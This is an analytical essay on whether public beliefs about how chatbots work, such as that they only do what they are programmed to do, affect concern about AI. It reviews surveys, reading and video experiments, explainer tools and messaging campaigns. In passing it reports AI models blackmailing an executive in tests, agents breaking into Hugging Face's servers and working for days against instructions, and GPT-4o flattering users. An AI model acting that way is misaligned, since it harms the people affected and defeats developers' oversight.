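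Being willing to use AI is also different from believing it is safe. Tully and colleagues found that differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the link between knowledge and receptivity. Two thirds of Pew's youngest respondents use chatbots, yet nearly half of the group expect AI to harm society.

The finding gives companies a reason not to explain their products too well. Longoni concludes in a summary that demystifying AI could make it less appealing, and that "an aura of magic" might help to sell it.

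### Beliefs and worries in the same survey

The most direct test would compare the concerns of people who hold one of the beliefs with those of people who don't. Eom and colleagues asked the same 2,519 people whether generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do and how risky it is, but they did not report how the answers to the two questions were related. Gottfried and colleagues report no question about how chatbots work, so their survey can't be used to make this comparison for either concern or support for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of self-described experts with people who did badly on its quiz comes closest, but it involves how much people think they know and provides little information about any particular belief.

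The published totals from the Wisconsin survey give a minimum for how many people who held the programming belief still saw some risk in AI. In the survey, 41.5 per cent agreed with the statement of the belief, and 21.1 per cent thought generative AI would be not at all or mostly not risky for society. Even if all the unworried people held the belief, 20.4 per cent of the sample, or 49 per cent of the believers, would still have thought generative AI at least somewhat risky. For AI in general, where 14.4 per cent were unworried, the same calculation gives at least 65 per cent of believers.

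We can conclude almost nothing else from the totals. About 40 per cent rated generative AI very or extremely risky, and that group could consist almost entirely of people who believe chatbots only repeat what was put into them, or include none of them.

Asked about using AI in science and technology, 69.5 per cent of respondents agreed that it would have harmful consequences that nobody intended. Since 41.5 per cent agreed that machines do only what people tell them, and the two figures add up to 111, at least 11 per cent agreed with both statements. This is Wiener's position on the bottle factory, and it is consistent. For these people, at least, the programming belief did not rule out worrying about unintended harm.

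Eom and colleagues could answer this question with data they already have. Roughly 1,045 of their respondents agreed with the programming belief and 839 disagreed. With groups of that size, a difference in concern would need to be about five percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, or slightly larger after accounting for survey weighting.

### An experiment with reading packets

Experiments avoid the problem of groups that differ in many ways by assigning treatments at random. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages. The researchers kept the 815 people who got at least seven of nine comprehension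 questions right.

Two of the five packets of articles explained large language models, and two explained recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The packets in each pair gave the same facts in different words. One made the AI the actor and used verbs associated with people, as in the statement that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other presented the AI as something people use, and its version of that statement was that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic risks, an article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests.

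The wording comparison is relevant to the hypothesis because the four beliefs make a chatbot seem like a thing that people operate. If seeing a chatbot that way reassures people, readers of the plain version should have worried less about losing control than readers of the version in which the AI thinks and decides.

Hou and colleagues measured the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

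Bayes factor for an effect = P(data | there is an effect) ÷ P(data | there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. Hou and colleagues treated anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. This method suits the question better than an ordinary significance test, which can fail to find an effect but cannot provide evidence that none exists.

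The table shows results for all 13 outcomes. The first two columns of figures cover the 97 people who read the danger packet. The last column combines results from the four other packets.

| Outcome | Change after danger packet | Bayes factor for a change | Bayes factor for no effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | +0.02 | 0.21 | 6.67 |
| Developer's responsibility | +0.05 | 0.31 | 6.36 |
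| AI system's own responsibility | −0.07 | 0.45 | 7.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | 0.68 | 7.14 |
| AI will match doctors | −0.04 | 0.45 | 4.93 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | −0.06 | 0.80 | 6.19 |
| AI will match teachers | +0.04 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Would prefer AI to teachers | −0.04 | 0.71 | 5.87 |
| AI will replace experts | +0.09 | 2.60 | 4.90 |
| AI can replace human company | −0.03 | 0.51 | 3.82 |
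| Previous six combined | 0.00 | 0.14 | 9.17 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | 36.87 | 7.96 |
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | 147,324 | 8.21 |

Responsibility is ranked from 1 (most responsible) to 3, so a negative change means more blame. Control, testing and society use five-point scales. The other figures are shares of people, so +0.09 means an increase of nine percentage points.

Wording made almost no difference. Subtracting the published averages gives combined effects of roughly 0.03 or less on every outcome, and the data favour no effect for 12 of the 13. The danger packet clearly changed two answers, making readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe.

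The result is weaker for language models alone, the comparison most relevant to beliefs about chatbots. Agreement that humans might lose control fell by 0.29 among readers of the human-like version and by 0.41 among readers of the plain one. The hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but the Bayes factor for no effect was only 1.94, so the data are inconclusive. Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expect. When Hou and colleagues halved the expected effect, the evidence on loss of control became inconclusive for recommendation systems too.

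### Reading the loss-of-control result again

Participants seemed slightly less worried about losing control after reading the danger packet, probably because the statements they judged had changed. Before reading, participants judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, including that humans may no longer be able to turn off a sufficiently advanced system. All five groups agreed less with the second set than with the first.

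The second set of answers is more informative on its own, because everyone judged the same statements and the groups had started at nearly the same level. Average agreement was 3.07 among people who read the danger packet, about 2.85 among those who read about language models, and about 2.47 among those who read about recommendation systems. The warning therefore probably raised concern about loss of control, compared with reading something neutral. Hou and colleagues do not report a test of these differences, and the danger group is small.

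Among people who read about a neutral topic, those given an explanation of language models were more inclined to think that humans could lose control of AI than those given articles about film recommendations. This fits the idea that learning how chatbots work makes people worry more. However, the language-model packet also included OpenAI's announcement of o1, in which the company claimed that the model performed about as well as PhD students on difficult tests. Readers may have reacted to what the models can do rather than how they work. The articles about recommendations may also have calmed people down, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no group that read nothing.

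None of this tests the four beliefs directly. Hou and colleagues did not ask participants how they thought chatbots produce answers, and both versions of the language-model packet contained the same facts about training. A reader who believed that a chatbot looks up answers could have kept or lost that belief after reading either version.

### Warnings of catastrophe and present harms

The danger packet made people more pessimistic about AI, but it might also have reduced their other worries. Bender and Hanna say that predictions of doom draw attention away from harms people already suffer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people saw news headlines that presented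 AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout the study, they worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This counters the claim that an individual reader has a fixed supply of worry. It does not address Bender and Hanna's broader complaint, because newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, and a survey of readers would not detect either problem.

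The study also casts some doubt on the hypothesis that believing chatbots only repeat their inputs makes people immune to warnings about loss of control. If it did, warnings should have little effect on a public where that belief is common, but they do have an effect. However, an average effect cannot rule out the possibility that the warnings influenced only people who did not hold the belief.

### Explaining the machine

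Another experiment comes closer to changing what people believe about how chatbots work. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. One video described the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another described them as tools, and the third described them as companions.

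Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as holding intentions or feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The increase was larger for emotional capacities (2.15 compared with 1.62), but bodily ones showed no clear increase. The effect remained when the researchers left out capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own.

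The machine video did not lower these ratings compared with no video. Most people already rated the models low, so there was little to correct. The video did make people feel warmer towards language models (an average of 4.98 on a seven-point scale, against 4.48 for those who saw no video) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. If understanding the mechanism raised concern, one would expect the opposite. But the video was brief and friendly, and the researchers did not ask about risk in this study. People can like chatbots and still fear what a more powerful system might do.

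In a second study with 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Explaining the mechanism therefore made people more careful about errors while leaving them feeling friendlier. This is limited evidence that understanding can change how people behave towards one kind of risk without making them more anxious in general.

### Other reasons to worry

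Beliefs about how chatbots work are one of several possible explanations for why people worry about AI. Distrust of the people who control it is a strong candidate. About six in ten of Pew's respondents lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

Beliefs about chatbots can hardly explain how confidence in regulation has changed. Between 2024 and 2026, when a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government fell from 70 to 61 per cent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 per cent. Democrats are now also more likely than Republicans to distrust AI companies, by 65 to 53 per cent, though there was no meaningful difference two years earlier. The parties' ideas about how language models work are very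 unlikely to have diverged that much in two years.

Films explain less of the public's concern about AI than people often assume. When Gottfried and colleagues surveyed people about what comes to mind first when they think of AI, far more named chatbots than robots or science fiction. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still have absorbed a fear of machines from *The Terminator*, but if films were the main source of concern, more people would probably mention them first.

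The Next Web (2026) reports Pew figures showing that 23 per cent of the public, but 73 per cent of AI experts, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. This is the largest gap between well-informed people and the public in any of these surveys. The experts are hardly neutral, since many earn their living from AI and people who disliked it were less likely to enter the field. Views about jobs also cannot fully explain how people feel about AI, because the danger packet made people gloomier about its effect on society without changing their combined answers about AI replacing human work.

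Personal experience seems to have the opposite effect. Chatbot users mostly report small benefits, and three in ten American adults say chatbots help them to be productive, while 5 per cent say the opposite. In both the Wisconsin and Pew surveys, people expected AI to be worse for others than for themselves. In Wisconsin's, 49 per cent saw high risk for society but only 24 per cent for themselves. In Pew's, 40 per cent expected a negative effect on society and 31 per cent on their own lives. People's concern about society therefore does not simply reflect their own experiences.

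The lookup belief could even strengthen worries about privacy. Roughly seven in ten of Pew's respondents thought AI would make their personal information less secure. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees imagined a chatbot as a giant archive that includes other users' conversations, and someone who pictures it that way has an obvious reason to agree.

### One belief, two opposite worries

The programming belief could make people fear the machine less and distrust the company more, and a general question about risk would then miss both effects. Marcus used the belief to blame OpenAI for the break-in at Hugging Face, while Higgins used it mostly to dismiss the warnings that followed. When GPT-4o began to flatter users in April 2025, a person who held this belief would have concluded that somebody at OpenAI had told it to, presumably to keep people using it. Someone who knew about training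 would have seen a side effect of rewarding responses that users liked.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people believe chatbots only repeat what was put into them and 100 do not. Among those who don't, 30 worry about machines getting out of control and 20 others worry about companies misusing them. Among the believers, 10 worry about the machines and 40 others about the companies. A pollster who asks both groups whether AI is very risky will find that 50 per cent of each say yes, and may conclude that the belief makes no difference, when it has shifted the worry of 20 people in every hundred from the machines to the companies.

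Survey evidence that the programming belief increases distrust of companies is only indirect. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.6 per cent disagreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest and 28.9 per cent agreed, but nobody has shown that those who disagreed were more likely to hold the belief.

People generally place responsibility on humans when they have to choose. Hou and colleagues described cases such as a restaurant chatbot giving wrong information about allergies, and asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. On average the AI system came last in every group, before and after reading. Even people who had just read about AI pursuing power and blackmailing an executive kept roughly the same order. They became more pessimistic about AI, but not clearly more willing to blame it. Most of Eom and colleagues'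 respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for their decisions, but that survey did not offer anyone else to blame.

The belief that chatbots only repeat what was put into them makes AI companies seem to be scheming. Correcting it might not make anyone trust those companies more, because a person who learns that developers cannot fully predict what training will do may think it reckless to sell the result.

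A pollster could separate these worries by asking people how likely an AI system is to act against its makers' wishes, how likely its makers are to use it against the public, and how chatbots produce their answers. If the hypothesis is right, people who hold the programming belief will rate the first risk as less likely than other people do. If they also rate the second as more likely, an accurate explanation of chatbots might shift some of their concern from the companies to the machines without changing its overall level.

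## Attempts to correct the beliefs

People who try to correct the public's picture of AI disagree about whether it is more important to correct the belief that machines have minds of their own or the belief that programmers decide everything a machine does. A message that weakens one of these beliefs can strengthen the other.

### One-sentence definitions

The most extensive tests come from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit concerned mainly with inequality that advises advocacy groups on how to talk about social issues. In earlier interviews, reported in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021), people fixated on "robot takeovers" and overlooked how algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care pass on discrimination. The institute therefore looked for wording that would shift attention from takeovers to discrimination.

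It began with a pilot survey that asked 250 people to define AI in their own words. The answers fell into four themes: AI imitates human intelligence; people create it, and it needs their programming and input; it is a kind of computation; or it is a sentient being that acts on its own. The answers about programming and input come close to the programming belief, and those about a sentient being nearly contradict it.

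Each person then read one of five one-sentence definitions of AI. The simplest described AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. Another added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Afterwards 21 per cent, or about 50 people, said that their understanding of AI had changed. Respondents also rated nine statements about AI before and after reading, and their ratings improved. The FrameWorks Institute concluded that seeing such a definition was enough to improve understanding.

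The pilot cannot support that conclusion, because every participant read a definition. A group that rated the statements twice without reading a definition might also have improved, since people often reconsider an answer when they see a question again, or guess what the researchers hope to hear.

One of the nine statements was that AI "is only as good as the data it is given". The experiments with mislabelled images and weak chess players contradict this if it is taken strictly, but the institute's later messages present it to readers as a fact.

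### Messages about bias

Three online experiments with 7,867 American adults followed, this time with a control group that read nothing. Everyone else spent at least 30 seconds on one of 32 short messages and then answered questions about AI, bias and policy. If the institute divided people evenly, about 225 read each message. The table shows the effects for which the institute published figures.

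| Message | Main point | Change compared with people who read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement (two versions) | People choose the data, design and test the system, and interpret its results | Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by 4.4 and 6.2 per cent |
| Garbage in, garbage out (two versions) | AI is only as good as its training data, so biased data gives harmful results | Six changes of about 3 to 7 per cent in beliefs about bias, only two of them statistically significant |
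| Amplifier | AI amplifies the biases of society | Agreement that AI is unbiased fell by 4.0 per cent; agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by 3.6 per cent, a marginal result |
| Echo | AI results echo the biases of society | Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.8 per cent, which could easily be chance |
| Echo with power | AI echoes the interests of powerful people | The same agreement rose by 6.5 per cent |

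These effects are small, and the institute measured them immediately after people read the message. Some may be due to chance, because thirty-two messages and five sets of questions make 160 comparisons with the control group. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about eight of these would look significant even if no message had any effect. The institute describes no correction for this, and it published figures only for the results that support its recommendations.

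The experiments also asked how much people supported policies such as federal approval of training data or a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm. The published results include no effect on these answers. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, nevertheless advises that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation. The evidence for this seems to be interviews, without a control group, in which people talked more about regulation after reading such a message. The guide also recommends a definition whose wording the institute did not test.

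Several messages replace one mistaken belief with another. The institute's advice to say that AI "echoes what is in the data" comes very close to the repetition belief, because an echo only returns sounds that somebody has already made. The phrase describes biased predictions well enough, but it is wrong for a system that proves a new theorem. The message about human involvement ends with the claim that humans are required to interpret AI results and put them to use. That was mostly true when the institute tested the message in 2023, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 without a person interpreting anything first.

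Corrections can also get details wrong. The FrameWorks Institute recommends concrete examples, and one of them resembles the health-cost algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. In the institute's version, insurers label patients with low past spending as high-risk and refuse them treatment. The real algorithm gave such patients low scores and so passed them over for extra help. The example is right about who was harmed but gets the scoring backwards.

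### Interactive explanations

Other researchers have tried to show people how a language model works. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a web page that runs the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, in the visitor's browser. Visitors type some text and watch the model calculate a probability for each possible next token. They can also change the temperature and watch the probabilities shift. Someone who thinks a chatbot fetches finished replies can see that the model builds its text one token at a time and could have produced different text.

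The researchers compared the page with a popular blog post and a popular series of videos. They recruited people who knew little about generative AI but wanted to learn, let them study for up to 45 minutes, and then gave them a seven-question quiz. People who had used the page got 73.3 per cent right on average, significantly more than either other group. The researchers left out 38 people who rushed or could not answer simple questions about the material, which left a final sample of 90. The result therefore applies to people who paid attention, and it does not show what they remembered a month later.

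People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the page, but scored no better than those who read the blog post. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can make people feel they understand more than a quiz shows they do. One viewer who had rated their understanding four out of five admitted to not really remembering the details.

PatchLens, the tool by Lincroft and colleagues, goes further inside the model. A learner enters two unfinished sentences, one completed by the Eiffel Tower's city and the other by the Colosseum's, and sees the model's state at each layer as a list of words. The learner can then drag a state from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt. When the researchers did this at layer 20 of a 70-billion-weight model, the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Because changing an intermediate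 step changed the answer, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model retrieves a stored reply to the question.

In a study with 61 non-experts, however, PatchLens did not teach measurably more than Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions correctly, against 8.66 for Transformer Explainer users. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Lincroft and colleagues call this result inconclusive and do not claim that the tools are equally good. The study did not test participants beforehand or include a group that used neither tool, so it cannot show how much either tool taught.

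The test is useful because its wrong answers include versions of the lookup and programming beliefs. In a question about how a chatbot's model decides what text to produce, the wrong options are that it works like a search engine, that it returns exact answers from stored training data, and that it follows rules experts wrote by hand. In another, about why a chatbot invented a court case, one wrong option is that it learned the false fact from its training data.

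One of the questions that PatchLens users found hardest was also the closest to the lookup belief. It was about what a model did when it gave a correct answer without a search tool. The official answer is that the model generated the answer from patterns and looked nothing up. One of the wrong options is that it applied facts and rules memorised in training. Someone could reasonably choose that option if they knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a remembered link between Dallas and Austin, alongside a two-step inference.

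Examining a model's internals can also remove people's beliefs without giving them better ones. Before building PatchLens, the researchers ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students examined a model's layers. Most said they had learned something, but the students who were most confident at the start became less confident. One student with a background in computer science reported understanding "a lot less" about how language models work.

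### Falling scores and rising confidence

The most discouraging result comes from *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 605 people an interactive tutorial on one of four topics, the same material as a static document, or nothing. People who used the interactive tutorial improved their scores on fairness, diversity and how datasets are put together, but scores on language models fell in all three groups.

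Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than the other topics because they work with probabilities. Lincroft and colleagues wonder whether the tutorial showed the wrong part of the model. Neither suggestion explains why people who saw no tutorial also did worse the second time. Harder questions would explain it, and with only two scenario questions on the topic before the tutorial, a small difference in difficulty would affect the results a lot. People also had to spot risks in accounts of real AI incidents and choose remedies, so the questions did not measure beliefs about how a chatbot produces its answers.

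By contrast, people became more confident in their knowledge of AI. On a five-point scale, those who took an interactive tutorial on language models rated their own knowledge 0.21 points higher afterwards, and those who read the static version rated it 0.15 points higher.

Studies also conflict on what people do after an explanation. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop students from accepting its wrong recommendations, but made them ignore more of its correct ones. They also cite a study by Clerc and colleagues in which students judged a chatbot's responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop. The workshop may have worked better because it was longer and covered how to question a chatbot. Knowing that a model predicts tokens gives a person reason to doubt any answer, but doesn't help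 them identify the wrong ones.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Campaigners who warn about loss of control mostly want to correct the programming belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". They argue that developers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's weights but not the resulting weights, so nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave. A related slogan is that nobody knows how AI works.

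The argument for these phrases is that people think of AI as software, and of software as something a person wrote line by line. If they learn that nobody wrote the part that matters, they lose their reason to think that somebody must have intended, or at least foreseen, whatever it does. The phrase "grown, not crafted" fits the K2 Team's release, where people wrote the code but not the weights.

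One objection to the word "grown" is that it suggests a living thing. Plants and animals grow, and animals try to stay alive, so a listener may conclude that a chatbot has urges of its own, especially if they already picture robots from films. Suggestion had a similar effect in the Princeton experiment with short videos, where people who saw language models presented as companions credited them with mental capacities that the video had never mentioned.

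The slogan that AI is grown rather than crafted leaves out much of what engineers do. They choose the data, decide which answers to reward and write the system prompt. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, replacing the insecure code in the training examples with secure code almost eliminated the hostile answers. A company whose model does harm could also use "we grew it" as an excuse. Defenders of the slogan can answer that farmers choose the seed and the field and remain responsible for the crop, and that animal breeders get traits they never asked for. This reply is fair, but it takes more words than the slogan.

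Developers know how training works, and Anthropic's researchers have traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, so "nobody knows how it works" is false if taken literally. A more careful claim is that nobody can yet explain most of a model's answers in detail or reliably predict what it will do in a new situation.

People may also misunderstand the slogan. Many already don't understand how their phone or microwave works, so they may hear "nobody knows" as "people like me don't know". The warning could also make AI more appealing to others, since Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who saw AI as magical were more willing to use it.

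Evidence that either phrase changes minds is indirect. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, both groups that read about language models saw some version of the claim that nobody fully understands these models, so comparing the two wordings cannot show the effect of the claim itself.

### Two aims in conflict

The FrameWorks Institute tells campaigners to say that AI lacks human awareness. In its focus groups and interviews, some people argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. Being told that AI isn't conscious seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control. The institute counts this as a success because it regards takeover as an unrealised, dystopian worry that distracts from bias.

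Yudkowsky and Soares would consider the same result a failure. It also rests on a bad inference, because a system can act against its makers' wishes without being conscious. Samuel reasoned in a similar way in 1960, when he argued that machines are harmless because they have no will. The institute itself notes a different drawback, that people who hear that AI has no human awareness may decide it has no human failings either and trust its results too much. It therefore advises campaigners to also explain how people and their biases enter the data.

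That advice addresses error and bias, but every sentence it adds about human involvement supports the idea that machines do only what people decide. One of the institute's sample lines is that AI "reflects the choices humans make". Its questionnaire has the same slant, since it scores agreement that AI "does not need human input" as a misconception. Someone who had read OpenAI's account of agents that worked for days against its instructions might agree at least somewhat with that statement and lose marks.

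The conflict may be avoidable. The institute wants to calm fears of takeover so that people will pay attention to present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not make readers less concerned about those harms. Hou and colleagues also did not find that describing models in plain, mechanical language clearly reduced concern about losing control. The explicit statement that AI isn't conscious, with the implication that people are therefore in charge, may be what reassured the institute's participants.

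An experiment could separate the effects of telling people that chatbots are not conscious from the effects of telling them that chatbots sometimes do things their developers tried to prevent. It would randomly assign people to read one statement, the other, both, or neither, then ask them how chatbots produce answers, whether chatbots have minds, and how likely chatbots are to act against their makers' wishes. If people who read both statements doubted that chatbots have minds but still thought developers could lose control of them, campaigners on both sides could use the same explanation.
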